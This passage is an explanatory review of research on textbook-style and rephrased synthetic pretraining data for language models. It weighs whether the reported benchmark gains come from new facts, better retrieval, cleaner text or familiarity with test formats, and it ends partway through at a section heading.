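# Do textbook-style and rephrased training data teach language models knowledge or the format of the tests?

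## What the data are, and the rival explanations of the gains

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a large language model. The model works through a large body of text, often trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and predicts each next token. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's numerical weights to improve later predictions slightly. Nobody marks which sentences state facts. The model learns a fact, such as the name of Mongolia's capital, because it helps predict the text.

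Most of the text used to train language models comes from web crawls, and much of it is poor, such as product pages, menus and half-sentences. Good web text is also running short. Developers have therefore turned to text that another language model has written or rewritten, and this was common practice by 2025. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI team, 2025) lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using rewritten text or gaining from it.

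The case for such text rests largely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. MMLU, for example, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. The DatologyAI team trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens each and averaged their scores over 14 benchmarks. Ordinary web text gave 56.6%. When Cosmopedia, a public collection of generated textbooks and similar texts, made up 40% of the tokens, the average was 58.6%, and with the company's own rewritten text, BeyondWeb, it was 63.7%. (The company sells data curation. It also started from better web pages than the baseline contained, so rewriting does not account for all of the last gap.)

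A higher score of this kind has several possible causes. The higher-scoring model may have learned facts that the other lacks, it may produce the same facts more readily, or it may have been trained on more text that looks like a test.

### Two ways of making the data

The model that writes the training text is the generator; the model that trains on it and then takes the tests is the student.

To make textbook-style data, a developer lists topics and prompts a language model to write a chapter on each. Microsoft began this line of work in 2023 with phi-1, a small model for programming. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained it on 6 billion tokens of selected web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. For its successor, phi-1.5, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, generated roughly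 20 billion tokens from 20,000 topics in common sense and general knowledge, adding samples of web text to the prompts for variety. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, made the open counterpart, Cosmopedia, using the open model Mixtral 8x7B to generate more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories. The company called the choice of prompts crucial because they had to cover many topics with few duplicates, so the team varied the seed texts, formats and intended readers.

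Synthetic textbooks, like real ones, have exercises. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) generated chapters of about 450 tokens each and note that these often included exercises. *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024) includes a prompt for generating three to five textbook passages, followed by a multiple-choice question on their most complex ideas. Textbook-style data can therefore have the format of a test even when nobody had a benchmark in mind.

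Rephrased data start from an existing document, the source text. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) prompted the generator, Mistral-7B, to paraphrase web passages one at a time in four styles: language for toddlers, Wikipedia-style English, terse scholarly prose, and questions with answers. They kept passages under 300 tokens because paraphrases of longer ones tended to lose information. They then trained the student model on equal parts original and rewritten text.

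The generator can be small because the facts come from the web page. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to turn web pages into tables, tutorials, mathematics problems and FAQs. They produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU hours, whereas Cosmopedia took more than 10,000 GPU hours to produce 25 billion.

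Later work has combined the two methods. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) describe 50 broad types of data generated for phi-4, about 400 billion tokens in total. Much of the work was rewriting passages from web pages, books and code into exercises and discussions. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrieve documents on a subject, group them and plan a table of contents. The generator then writes each section from ten retrieved chunks of text. The resulting 686,000 books are written as textbooks and draw their content from source text.

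The difference still matters because it determines where the facts come from. A generator given only a topic draws on what is in its weights, including errors, whereas one rewriting a page should use only what the page contains. In practice, generators add details when they rewrite. Maini and colleagues print a sample about turkey burgers in which the encyclopedic version gives a cooking time of about five minutes on each side, though the source passage gives none. Another source passage, about a used car, breaks off after "rated 8.4 by The", and the generator completed the name of the website. Maini and colleagues compared numerical representations of 1,000 pairs of original and rewritten passages, found them very similar, and concluded that rewriting keeps the meaning without adding information. However, adding a detail as small as a cooking time would hardly affect that kind of similarity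 measure.

### One paragraph in three forms

The passage below is invented, as are the town, the bridge and its builder.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | Finally made it to Tarnsby!! old iron bridge still shut to cars (boo) but u can walk it. guy in the cafe says Ada Renwick built it, 1887, she did the station too. Parking £4. MORE PICS >> next post |
| Encyclopedic | Tarnsby Bridge is an iron bridge in the town of Tarnsby. Ada Renwick, who also built the town's railway station, completed it in 1887. Pedestrians may cross the bridge, but it does not carry motor traffic. |
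| Question and answer | Question: Who built the iron bridge at Tarnsby? Answer: Ada Renwick. Question: In what year? Answer: 1887. Question: Can cars cross it? Answer: No, only pedestrians. |

All three versions contain the builder's name and the date. The encyclopedic one drops the parking charge and the navigation links, and puts the bridge's name close to the builder's. The third version also trains the student model to predict "Ada Renwick" straight after a question about the builder and the word "Answer:".

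Many tests also use those two labels. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for running benchmarks, puts "Question:" before most items and "Answer:" after them, and Maini and colleagues ask the generator for the same tags in their question-and-answer prompt. A textbook-style treatment would start from a topic such as Victorian ironwork, and the chapter would leave out the Tarnsby bridge unless the generator's weights happened to store facts about it.

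### How a test becomes a score

Some benchmarks are recall tests, such as the trivia set TriviaQA, where a model must answer from memory. Others are reading tests, such as SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage supplied with the question. A model could improve on reading tests without learning any new facts about the world.

A tester can give the student model only the question, which is zero-shot prompting, or put a few solved examples before the question, which is few-shot prompting. The examples show the layout and the kind of answer wanted without changing the model's weights. Pretrained models have not been trained to follow instructions, so testers often include examples. Abdin and colleagues used one to eight examples for the pretrained phi-4.

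The tester must also decide how to score multiple-choice questions. Gu and colleagues use the example of a school question about the main material of the Earth's core, with the choices basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In answer-letter scoring, the prompt lists the four choices with letters, and the tester checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability. In cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question. The tester appends the text of each answer in turn and takes the one with the highest probability.

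Long answers have low probabilities because they contain more tokens, so cloze scoring usually needs a correction. One method divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters in the answer. Another divides the probability of the answer after the question, P(a|q), by its probability after only the word "Answer:", and ranks the choices by the logarithm of that ratio.

The chance level, the score a model would average by picking answers at random, is 25% with four choices, 20% with five and 50% with two. A score of 30% on MMLU, which has four choices per question, is therefore very weak.

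Scoring a model by letters or by cloze can change its results a great deal. Gu and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter model through training and found that its MMLU scores with letters stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze scores had already been improving for some time. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, scored 22 models both ways on the same questions, zero-shot. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with cloze. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a scene, cloze gave the higher average, 70.8% compared with 34.4% for letters.

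Unfamiliar layout only partly explains these gaps. Lettered options also let a model compare the choices side by side, and cloze scoring cannot handle an answer such as "none of the above". But the facts in the weights were the same under both formats, and the gaps are far larger than the gains in the DatologyAI comparison. Up to ten solved examples narrowed the gaps but often did not close them.

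### The explanations, and who holds them

The gains may come from new facts that the generator adds. This is plausible for textbook-style data, since the generator has usually trained on far more text than the student. The DatologyAI team describe textbook generation as a use of a large model's stored knowledge. They also suggest that a generator may have added facts from its weights in one of their own experiments, where it continued web documents. Maini and colleagues reject this explanation for rephrased data because, in their view, rewriting cannot impart new knowledge and can only make pretraining faster.

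Better retrieval is a separate explanation. A student model can store a fact from the source text and still fail to produce it when asked. Abdin and colleagues give the example of a fact that appears only on web forums. They argue that a pretrained model will treat the fact as unlikely to appear in a chat, and that rewriting it in the style of a language model's answers makes it more accessible there. This claim concerns both format and knowledge, because the fact is not new but the student can now produce it in a setting where it previously could not. They support the claim with reasoning rather than an experiment, and phi-4's low scores on recall tests do not obviously support it.

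Li and colleagues had made a related suggestion that phi-1.5 seemed to store and access knowledge more efficiently than models trained on web data. They based this on programming scores, where they said phi-1.5 came quite close to phi-1 although most of phi-1.5's training text had nothing to do with code. But phi-1.5 scored 34.1% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, well below the 50.6% that phi-1 scored after an extra round of training on coding exercises. Programming scores are also weak evidence of how well a model recalls facts.

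Some developers explicitly support the idea that familiarity with the test format contributes to the gains. Maini and colleagues credit their gains both to the rewritten text's range of styles, which closely reflects the style of the evaluations, and to its higher quality than web text. In an appendix, they add that the student model learns the question-answer format during pretraining. Li and colleagues tentatively attribute phi-1.5's ability to follow simple instructions to the exercises and answers in its textbooks.

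Niklaus and colleagues warn that researchers need to separate the general quality of training data from its fit with the format of benchmarks. For example, their own table prompt has the generator turn a page into a table and then write a question and answer about it, and their benchmarks include a set of questions about tables.

The DatologyAI team tried to measure the effect of style using human-written text. They estimated that less than 2.7% of web text is conversational. In separate training runs, they raised that share to 10%, 20% and 50%, and found modest gains that soon levelled off. They conclude that style matters but is not sufficient. Their conversational text included transcripts and customer-support pages as well as question-and-answer forums, so the experiment is only weak evidence about the effect of test-like layout.

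The gains may also arise because the text is cleaner and denser. The encyclopedic version of the Tarnsby passage, for example, leaves out the details about parking. Abdin and colleagues add that generated text is easier to learn from, an effect they call "spoonfeeding", because each token follows predictably from those before it. A solution written by a person, by contrast, may open with the final answer, which no reader could guess at that point.

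The DatologyAI team tested density directly. They trained students with about 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, half of them good web text. For the other half, one student got Cosmopedia and another got an 8-billion-parameter generator's plain summaries of the same web text. Both averaged about 47%, against 45.5% for a student that saw the web text twice. Much of Cosmopedia's advantage may therefore come from condensation, but summarising also tidies the language and changes the register, so the test did not isolate density. BeyondWeb reached 50.4% in the same set-up, higher than either.

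A developer who chooses the topics of the training data can choose ones close to the tests. Maini and colleagues thought it unclear whether the phi models had gained from the quality of their data or from the selection of topics, and Li and colleagues themselves list "strategic topic selection" among the things a good dataset requires. This is not necessarily improper, since a textbook on school science ought to help with school science, but an average over benchmarks will then overstate how much the model has improved on other subjects. Rewriting a random sample of the web leaves the mix of topics roughly as it was, but in most of their experiments Niklaus and colleagues rewrote pages that a classifier had picked for their educational value, which changes the mix.

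Contamination could explain the gains, though nobody offers it as the reason for their own. Test questions, or close paraphrases of them, may reach the training text through the source pages or the generator's memory. Developers run overlap checks to rule this out, but these checks mostly look for shared sequences of words, so they can miss paraphrases.

Tao and colleagues have added the organisation of the text as a possible explanation, which the older papers did not consider. They trained one model on whole generated books and another on the same sections as separate documents. The model trained on whole books scored an average of 1.02 points higher across 28 benchmarks. Both models saw the same sentences, so new facts, density and contamination cannot explain the difference. The difference is small and comes from a single training run for each condition, but a smaller comparison using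 a second model also favoured whole books, this time over sections joined at random.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose that a test has four choices per question. Let k be the share of its answers that the student can retrieve, meaning that it can produce them in reply to at least some wording. Let f be the share of those that it can also express in the format of the test. It then answers the fraction kf correctly from knowledge and guesses at the rest:

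score = kf + (1 − kf)/4

The numbers below are made up. The last column gives the score after all three students have practised the format until f equals 1.

| Student | k | f | Score | Score after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on raw web text | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40% | 55% |
| More practice with the format | 0.4 | 0.75 | 47.5% | 55% |
| More retrievable knowledge | 0.6 | 0.5 | 47.5% | 70% |

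The second and third students have the same score for different reasons. The score depends only on the product of k and f, so measuring it more precisely cannot tell them apart. Practice can, because afterwards the student whose advantage was in the format scores the same as the one trained on raw web text, while the student with more retrievable knowledge stays 15 points ahead.

Applying the same formula to Lee and colleagues' MMLU averages gives a product of k and f of about 0.51 with answer letters and 0.20 with cloze scoring. The weights were the same in both cases, so if k was also the same, f was about two and a half times as large with answer letters.

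The formula treats every failure as a blind guess, but a student with partial knowledge can rule out some choices. Under cloze scoring, a student that doesn't know the answer will favour the most ordinary-sounding text, which may push its score below chance. The formula also does not distinguish facts new to the student from stored facts that have become retrievable, since both raise k. Memorised test questions would also raise k, as would choosing topics to match the test, though that gain would not carry over to other subjects.

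The formula also assumes that k and f change independently. If Abdin and colleagues are right about forum facts, rewriting changes both, and practice with questions might make some facts retrievable. The last column is also an idealisation because solved examples in the prompt do not reliably bring f to 1, as the results of Lee and colleagues show. The formula does not account for reasoning or for reading tests. It also ignores sampling error, which is not negligible on small benchmarks. The test set of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, has 500 items, so a score of 40% has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

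## The same source text rewritten in different styles

Suppose a developer uses one language model to rewrite the same web pages in two styles, encyclopedic prose and questions and answers. The developer then trains two models of equal size on equal numbers of tokens, one on each version. If one scores higher, the choice of topics cannot explain it, because both versions come from the same pages. Facts added during rewriting are also an unlikely explanation, though the rewriting model may add more in one style than in the other. The main remaining explanations are better retrieval, practice with the test format, and cleaner or denser text.

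### Encyclopedic prose against questions and answers

Maini and colleagues ran an early comparison of this kind in 2024, using text from C4, a cleaned web crawl. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters for 150 billion tokens each. One model trained only on 35 billion tokens of C4, repeated. Each of the others trained on the same C4 text plus rewrites of it in one style. They tested the models zero-shot on eight tests of general understanding and five of specialised knowledge.

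On the general tests, the student with question-answer rewrites averaged 48.4%, the one with Wikipedia-style rewrites 46.7%, and the one with C4 alone 46.2%. On the specialised tests, the averages were 45.0%, 40.8% and 42.4%, so the Wikipedia-style rewrites did worse there than no rewriting. The last column below shows how many points each test adds to the gap between the two styles. The first five rows are the specialised tests.

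| Test | Subject | C4 alone | Wikipedia-style | Question-answer | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Medical abstracts; yes, no or maybe | 55.0 | 46.2 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| SciQ | Science exams | 83.4 | 82.2 | 85.1 | 0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 27.0 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 0.4 |
| MMLU | Academic and professional subjects | 24.3 | 25.2 | 26.1 | 0.2 |
| MathQA | Mathematics problems | 22.5 | 23.1 | 22.5 | −0.1 |
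| BoolQ | Short passages; yes or no | 55.2 | 57.0 | 63.3 | 0.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 36.0 | 36.5 | 41.4 | 0.6 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 58.6 | 59.8 | 62.2 | 0.3 |
| LogiQA | Logic puzzles | 22.8 | 21.5 | 23.2 | 0.2 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 22.2 | 23.8 | 22.4 | −0.2 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 73.9 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 0.0 |
| HellaSwag | Continuing a scene | 44.5 | 44.5 | 44.6 | 0.0 |
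| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 56.1 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 0.0 |

PubMedQA accounts for 3.2 of the 4.2 points on the specialised tests. BoolQ and TruthfulQA together account for 1.4 of the roughly 1.8 points on the general ones. MMLU contributes almost nothing because all three students scored close to the 25% that guessing would give, so the comparison provides very little evidence about academic knowledge.

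PubMedQA and BoolQ are reading tests with only two or three possible answers. A model that answers "yes" too often will lose many points on them, whatever it knows. Question-answer rewrites give practice at choosing between yes and no. In one sample from Maini and colleagues, the question is whether a workplace survey is mandatory, and the answer begins with "No".

The PubMedQA gap is also unstable. When Maini and colleagues left out the original C4 text and trained students on rewrites alone, the two styles scored 59.4% and 59.2%. Adding C4 back lowered the Wikipedia-style student's score by 13 points and raised the question-answer student's by 3, and there is no obvious reason for either style to have that effect. In a smaller experiment, two 350-million-parameter students that trained only on C4, but on different amounts of it, differed by 4 points on the same test. Without PubMedQA, the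 gap on the specialised tests falls from 4.2 points to about 1.3, and the Wikipedia-style student matches the one trained on C4 alone.

The TruthfulQA result is harder to interpret. Maini and colleagues suggest that the generator may have corrected misconceptions as it rewrote the pages, which would mean it added information, something they otherwise deny. But the same generator wrote the Wikipedia-style text, and the student trained with that text gained only half a point over C4 alone. Either the generator corrected misconceptions mainly when writing answers, or the advantage comes from the form of the answers.

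Maini and colleagues think rewriting adds no new knowledge because models trained on more web text tended to score higher on the specialised tests. This evidence is weak. Doubling one web corpus from 160 to 320 billion tokens added only 0.2 points. In a longer training run, a model with a training set of 85 billion tokens from C4 and its rewrites scored 45.5%, level with TinyLlama, a public model with about ten times as much training text. These average scores cannot show whether a model learned a fact from a rewrite that it would not have learned from the original page.

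Putting solved examples in the prompt partly tests whether layout explains the benefit of question-answer rewrites. If the rewrites taught only the layout of a question, a few examples should give a model trained on C4 alone much of what it lacks. With 25 examples on ARC-Challenge, the model trained with question-answer rewrites still scored 36.4%, against 31.7% for the C4 model. With five examples on TruthfulQA, the scores were 40.6% and 33.4%. The C4 model was 1.2 points ahead on both HellaSwag and MMLU. Over six tests, the averages were 37.2% with the rewrites and 35.5% for C4 alone. Some of the advantage over raw web text therefore remains when the prompt shows the format. Maini and colleagues did not run this check on a model trained with Wikipedia-style rewrites, so it cannot separate the effect of questions from the effect of cleaner text.

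Training on both styles together gave slightly lower scores on the zero-shot tests than training on question-answer rewrites alone. This suggests that variety of style was not what helped. If it were, the combination should have beaten either style alone. Combining the styles slightly improved only the prediction of ordinary text.

### A replication with weaker results

Pieler, Bellagente and colleagues (2024) repeated the work on C4 in *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels*, using a 1.6-billion-parameter student and a newer version of the same generator. Their seven tests did not include PubMedQA, BoolQ or TruthfulQA, which had accounted for most of the gap.

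Among the models trained only on rewrites, the question-answer model averaged 55.7%, the Wikipedia-style model 55.4%, and a model trained on C4 rewritten in language for toddlers 55.8%. All three scored below the model trained on C4 itself, which averaged 57.6%. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, the question-answer model was 6 points behind the Wikipedia-style model. On the six tests that Maini and colleagues also used, the question-answer model led by 1.2 points, compared with 2.3 points for their matching models.

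Mixing question-answer rewrites with C4 in equal parts raised the average to 59.3%, 1.7 points above C4 alone. A mixture that drew on all four styles scored the same. Pieler and colleagues confirmed that rewrites help when a model also trains on the original text, but they found much smaller differences between the styles. They did not test C4 mixed with only Wikipedia-style rewrites.

The gain also depended on the source text. With FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages that a classifier picked for educational value, adding question-answer rewrites changed the average from 60.4% to 60.3%. If practice with questions were enough to raise these scores, they should have risen here too. The result fits better with the idea that rewriting repairs poor text, since the FineWeb-Edu pages needed less repair.

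Pieler and colleagues then trained the student models further on 200,000 chat conversations. They argue that if the advantage came only from practice at the task, it should have disappeared once every model had the same practice. The models trained on rewrites stayed 0.5 to 0.8 points ahead on one set of four tests, but on another set of seven they were level or behind by up to 1.7 points. Chat conversations are also poor practice for cloze-scored multiple choice, so the experiment does little to rule out format familiarity.

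### Twelve prompts on the same pages

In 2026, Niklaus and colleagues ran a much larger comparison while preparing FinePhrase, their public set of rewritten web pages. They again used educational text as the source, this time the FineWeb pages that a classifier had scored 4 or 5 out of 5 (FineWeb-HQ). Gemma 3 1B, a generator with 1 billion parameters, rewrote these pages using twelve prompts. For each prompt, they trained a student model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half rewrites and half unrewritten FineWeb-HQ.

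Five of the prompts came from Nemotron-CC, a dataset made by the chip company Nvidia:

- Diverse QA Pairs: up to eight questions with answers, including yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reading-comprehension questions, under the labels "Question:" and "Answer:".
- Extract Knowledge: the facts restated in the manner of textbooks and Wikipedia, without the parts that contain no useful knowledge.
- Distill: a condensed paraphrase that keeps technical terms and examples.
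- Wikipedia: almost word for word the encyclopedic prompt of Maini and colleagues.
- Knowledge List: a list of facts and figures.

Three more prompts came from other projects. Guided Rewrite makes the generator plan like an expert before it improves the page, Summarize makes it condense the page, and Continue makes it extend the page in the same style. Niklaus and colleagues wrote the other four, which turn the page into a mathematical word problem with a solution, a list of frequently asked questions, a table followed by one question and answer, or a step-by-step tutorial.

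They tested the students on 12 benchmarks, using three solved examples and cloze scoring. The results are not plain percentages of correct answers. For example, the students score around 6 on PIQA, where guessing would get half of the two-choice questions right.

| Training text | Questions in rewrites | Average | SQuAD v2 | ARC-Easy | TriviaQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-HQ, unrewritten | – | 11.82 | 34.5 | 17.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
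| Extract Knowledge | No | 11.81 | 34.5 | 17.5 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| Summarize | No | 13.01 | 39.6 | 19.5 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Knowledge List | No | 13.11 | 39.9 | 20.0 | 11.5 | 7.3 |
| Wikipedia | No | 13.14 | 42.9 | 19.5 | 11.8 | 7.4 |
| Distill | No | 13.17 | 39.7 | 20.3 | 12.6 | 7.5 |
| Guided Rewrite | No | 13.72 | 45.0 | 19.6 | 11.9 | 7.4 |
| Continue | No | 13.73 | 43.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 | 7.5 |
| Tutorial | No | 14.30 | 45.5 | 21.3 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
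| FAQ | Yes | 14.45 | 50.2 | 21.6 | 13.5 | 7.7 |
| Diverse QA Pairs | Yes | 14.58 | 51.7 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 7.5 |
| Table | Yes | 14.83 | 47.4 | 22.8 | 15.5 | 7.4 |
| Math | Yes | 15.31 | 53.8 | 20.7 | 14.5 | 7.7 |
| DCLM, unrewritten | – | 13.77 | 42.6 | 15.3 | 13.8 | 9.3 |

Niklaus and colleagues compare most of their results with DCLM, a separate web corpus, because it was the strongest unrewritten text they tried. Only five of their twelve prompts beat DCLM. But DCLM contains different pages, so isolating the effect of rewriting requires a comparison with FineWeb-HQ, the source text. Eleven of the twelve prompts improve on FineWeb-HQ.

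Extract Knowledge is the only prompt that doesn't help, even though its output should be the closest to textbook prose. In this experiment, restating facts in a textbook style didn't help by itself. The four prompts that produce questions rank highest, and the tutorial prompt, which produces none, comes close behind.

Small differences in the averages could be due to chance. Niklaus and colleagues trained students of four sizes on two mixtures with different random seeds (72 runs) and found standard deviations between 0.16 and 0.49 points, so the four prompts that scored between 13.01 and 13.17 are indistinguishable. The advantage of rewriting over FineWeb-HQ is much larger than this variation. With the table prompt and a better generator, it was between 4.7 and 5.2 points and did not shrink as students grew from 0.5 to 6.2 billion parameters.

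### Where the gains fall

On SQuAD, a reading test, every prompt that produces questions gives a score above 47, and no other prompt reaches 46. The prompts don't separate this way on ARC-Easy or on TriviaQA, a recall test. Diverse QA Pairs raised the SQuAD score by 17 points over the unrewritten source but the TriviaQA score by only 0.4, which was no better than the plain continuations.

Format familiarity would produce this pattern. The pattern also affects the averages, in which SQuAD has a weight of one twelfth. SQuAD accounts for about 1.4 of the 2.8 points that Diverse QA Pairs gained over the source. Without SQuAD, the lead of Diverse QA Pairs over Wikipedia-style rewriting would fall from 1.4 points to 0.7.

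The math prompt also had its largest effect on SQuAD, raising scores by 19 points. It raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 1.5. Word problems and reading tests both present some facts followed by questions about them. Some of the "math" text also isn't mathematics. In one published sample from another generator, SmolLM2, the question is who the architect Paul Revere Williams was, and the "solution" is a short biography. Niklaus and colleagues checked 10,000 of SmolLM2's math outputs and found that 23% contained no digits.

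But practice with questions cannot be the whole explanation. Wikipedia-style rewrites raised SQuAD scores by 8 points even though they contain no questions. Training on DCLM, which had not been rewritten, also gave a score 8 points higher than training on FineWeb-HQ. On DROP, a reading test whose questions often require counting or arithmetic, the best prompts were Tutorial and Knowledge List, which don't produce questions. The table prompt, which produces a question and answer, did worse.

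TriviaQA scores also rose under some prompts, by 3.8 points with tables and 2.8 with tutorials, so these students were recalling more facts. The table prompt ends with a question, but Diverse QA Pairs produces up to eight and barely changed the score. The number of questions therefore can't alone explain the gains, which may come from how tables and tutorials set out information.

Whether rewriting lowers HellaSwag scores depends on the baseline. Niklaus and colleagues report that it does, and they attribute the drop to less varied language. In their example, a student model whose training data included tables written by SmolLM2 scored 7.66, against 9.25 for one trained on DCLM. But a student trained on the unrewritten FineWeb-HQ pages scored 7.51, so most of the loss comes from the choice of pages. Rewriting did lower scores for students trained without any raw text, which scored between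 6.1 and 7.0 with the four new prompts.

Niklaus and colleagues warn about "benchmark-format alignment", but they still attribute the gains to reasoning steps and relations that rewriting makes explicit. They ran no experiment to separate this effect from practice with the format. Their results for individual tests partly separate the two, since much of the SQuAD gain looks like alignment with the format but the TriviaQA gains do not.

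### The generator's size and the share of rewritten text

Generators larger than 1 billion parameters did not produce steadily better training text, though they should have if rewriting worked by passing on the generator's knowledge. Niklaus and colleagues ran the math prompt with five sizes of Gemma 3. The student's average was 13.80 with a generator of 270 million parameters, 15.31 with 1 billion, and 14.76 with 27 billion. Even a student of 6.2 billion parameters did not improve steadily with generators above 1 billion.

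As the generator grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the SQuAD score fell from 53.8 to 42.1, which more than accounts for the drop in the average. The GSM8K score rose at every step, from 10.6 to 14.3, so a more capable generator evidently passes on some mathematical skill. The TriviaQA score, which measures factual knowledge, showed no similar rise. It was 14.5 with the 1-billion-parameter generator, 15.0 with 4 billion and 13.8 with 27 billion.

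DatologyAI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* found a clearer benefit from size, with averages of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2% for generators of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. But among four generators from different developers, the one that itself scored lowest on benchmarks produced the best training text. Both sets of results suggest that a generator's knowledge matters less for rewriting than how it carries out the task.

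The choice of small generator had a large effect. Niklaus and colleagues gave their four new prompts to six models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites averaged 16.55, while those trained on rewrites from the other five averaged between 14.49 and 15.54. Most of that lead again came from SQuAD. Training on SmolLM2's tables gave a SQuAD score 18.7 points above DCLM and almost 27 above the unrewritten source, while training on Gemma's tables gave a score only 4.8 points above DCLM. Both generators used the same prompt, so what a model learns from rewritten text depends on more than the format.

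Only 57% of the equations in SmolLM2's math outputs were correct, compared with 79% for Qwen 3. Niklaus and colleagues think the variety of SmolLM2's outputs made up for this. Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs had only 40 different openings, and more than 7,600 began with the same ten characters. SmolLM2's outputs had 1,897 different openings. Niklaus and colleagues also point out that SmolLM2's developers had trained it on rewriting tasks. Whatever the reason, students trained on the less accurate text scored higher on these tests, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that correct facts drive the gains.

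Niklaus and colleagues varied the share of rewritten text from 10% to 90%, using SmolLM2 and averaging over the four new prompts. The score was 15.1 at 10%, 16.4 at 50%, and about 16.8 from 60% onwards. The source alone scored 11.82, so about two-thirds of the largest gain came from roughly the first 2 billion rewritten tokens. A model could plausibly learn a layout that quickly, whereas it should keep learning new facts as it trains on more text. However, Niklaus and colleagues do not break these scores down by test, and a small amount of cleaner text might also have a large early effect.

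Rewriting poor pages helped much less than starting with good ones. When Niklaus and colleagues turned pages of low educational value into tutorials and mixed them with similar raw pages, ARC-Easy rose only from 3.9 to 5.7, while training on unrewritten FineWeb-HQ gave 17.3. Performance on school science depends heavily on what the pages are about, and a tutorial layout does not add missing subject matter.

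Finally, Niklaus and colleagues checked the training text for test questions by flagging any document that shared ten consecutive words with a test item. The rewrites from their four prompts had 735 flagged documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 in the source. Copied test questions are therefore unlikely to have caused the gains. The evidence against paraphrased questions is weaker, because rewriting prompts are meant to change the wording.

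### Summaries, textbooks and faithful rewrites

The DatologyAI team's plain summaries nearly matched Cosmopedia, which suggested that condensing text brings much of the benefit. The results of Niklaus and colleagues are partly consistent with this. Their Summarize prompt raised the average score 1.2 points above that of the unrewritten source, but it lowered the TriviaQA score slightly, from 11.6 to 10.8, perhaps because summaries leave out details.

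Cosmopedia itself did badly in their tests. A student trained on it alone scored 37.4 on SQuAD, better than the FineWeb-HQ student, but 2.3 on TriviaQA, where the FineWeb-HQ student scored 11.6. The generated textbooks apparently taught the student to answer questions about a passage without teaching it many of the facts needed for trivia questions.

The DatologyAI team also published results for each test for their 8-billion-parameter students. A student with question-answer rewrites in place of Cosmopedia averaged 58.4%, almost the same as the student with Cosmopedia, but the two gained on different tests.

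| Test | Web text alone | With question-answer rewrites | With Cosmopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 66.1 | 70.5 | 64.3 |
| RACE, middle-school reading exams | 47.7 | 54.5 | 52.1 |
| SciQ | 89.2 | 92.7 | 89.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 35.0 | 39.9 | 41.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 39.5 | 38.3 | 41.6 |
| HellaSwag | 65.7 | 64.3 | 68.2 |
| MMLU | 36.0 | 37.8 | 37.8 |

Question-answer rewrites helped most on BoolQ and RACE, which supply a passage, and on SciQ. Textbooks helped more on school science and on continuing a scene. The pattern was much the same for student models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The two kinds of data would look interchangeable in an average over the 14 tests, but a different choice of tests could have put either one clearly ahead. The textbooks may also contain different facts from the rewrites, because this comparison does not hold the source text fixed.

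A rewrite can also improve a page without changing its layout. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) trained small generators to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each output and adjusts the model towards higher-scoring ones. Rewrites scored higher if a quality model rated them above the original, and if they kept the original's meaning, layout and approximate length. This scoring did not encourage the generators to turn ordinary prose into questions and answers. In a sample of 30,000 pages, the rewrites preserved 95% of the key points.

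Yu and Xiong tested student models on 22 tasks, scored so that guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100. The table gives the average scores on these tasks and on five tasks that test world knowledge. The faithful rewrites in the table come from their 1-billion-parameter generator.

| Student and tests | Raw web text | Wikipedia-style rewrites added | Faithful rewrites added |
|---|---|---|---|
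| 1.4 billion parameters, all tasks | 28.6 | 28.3 | 29.7 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, world knowledge | 28.7 | 27.6 | 29.8 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, all tasks | 35.4 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, world knowledge | 36.5 | 35.3 | 37.2 |

The faithful rewrites kept the original layout, so familiarity with the test format is a poor explanation for their gains of 1.2 and 1.3 points. Wikipedia-style rewrites, which omitted more of the key points, lowered world-knowledge scores at both sizes. This supports the view that cleaner wording raises scores and that losing details lowers them.

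Part of the gain may be due to selection, because a classifier chose the best rewrites before training. Part may also be due to less repetition, since the raw-text students repeated their pages about four times, while the others had twice as much distinct text and repeated it half as often. Yu and Xiong tried giving the 1.4-billion-parameter student twice as much distinct raw text, but its score fell to 27.1, presumably because the extra pages were worse.

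### What changes along with the style

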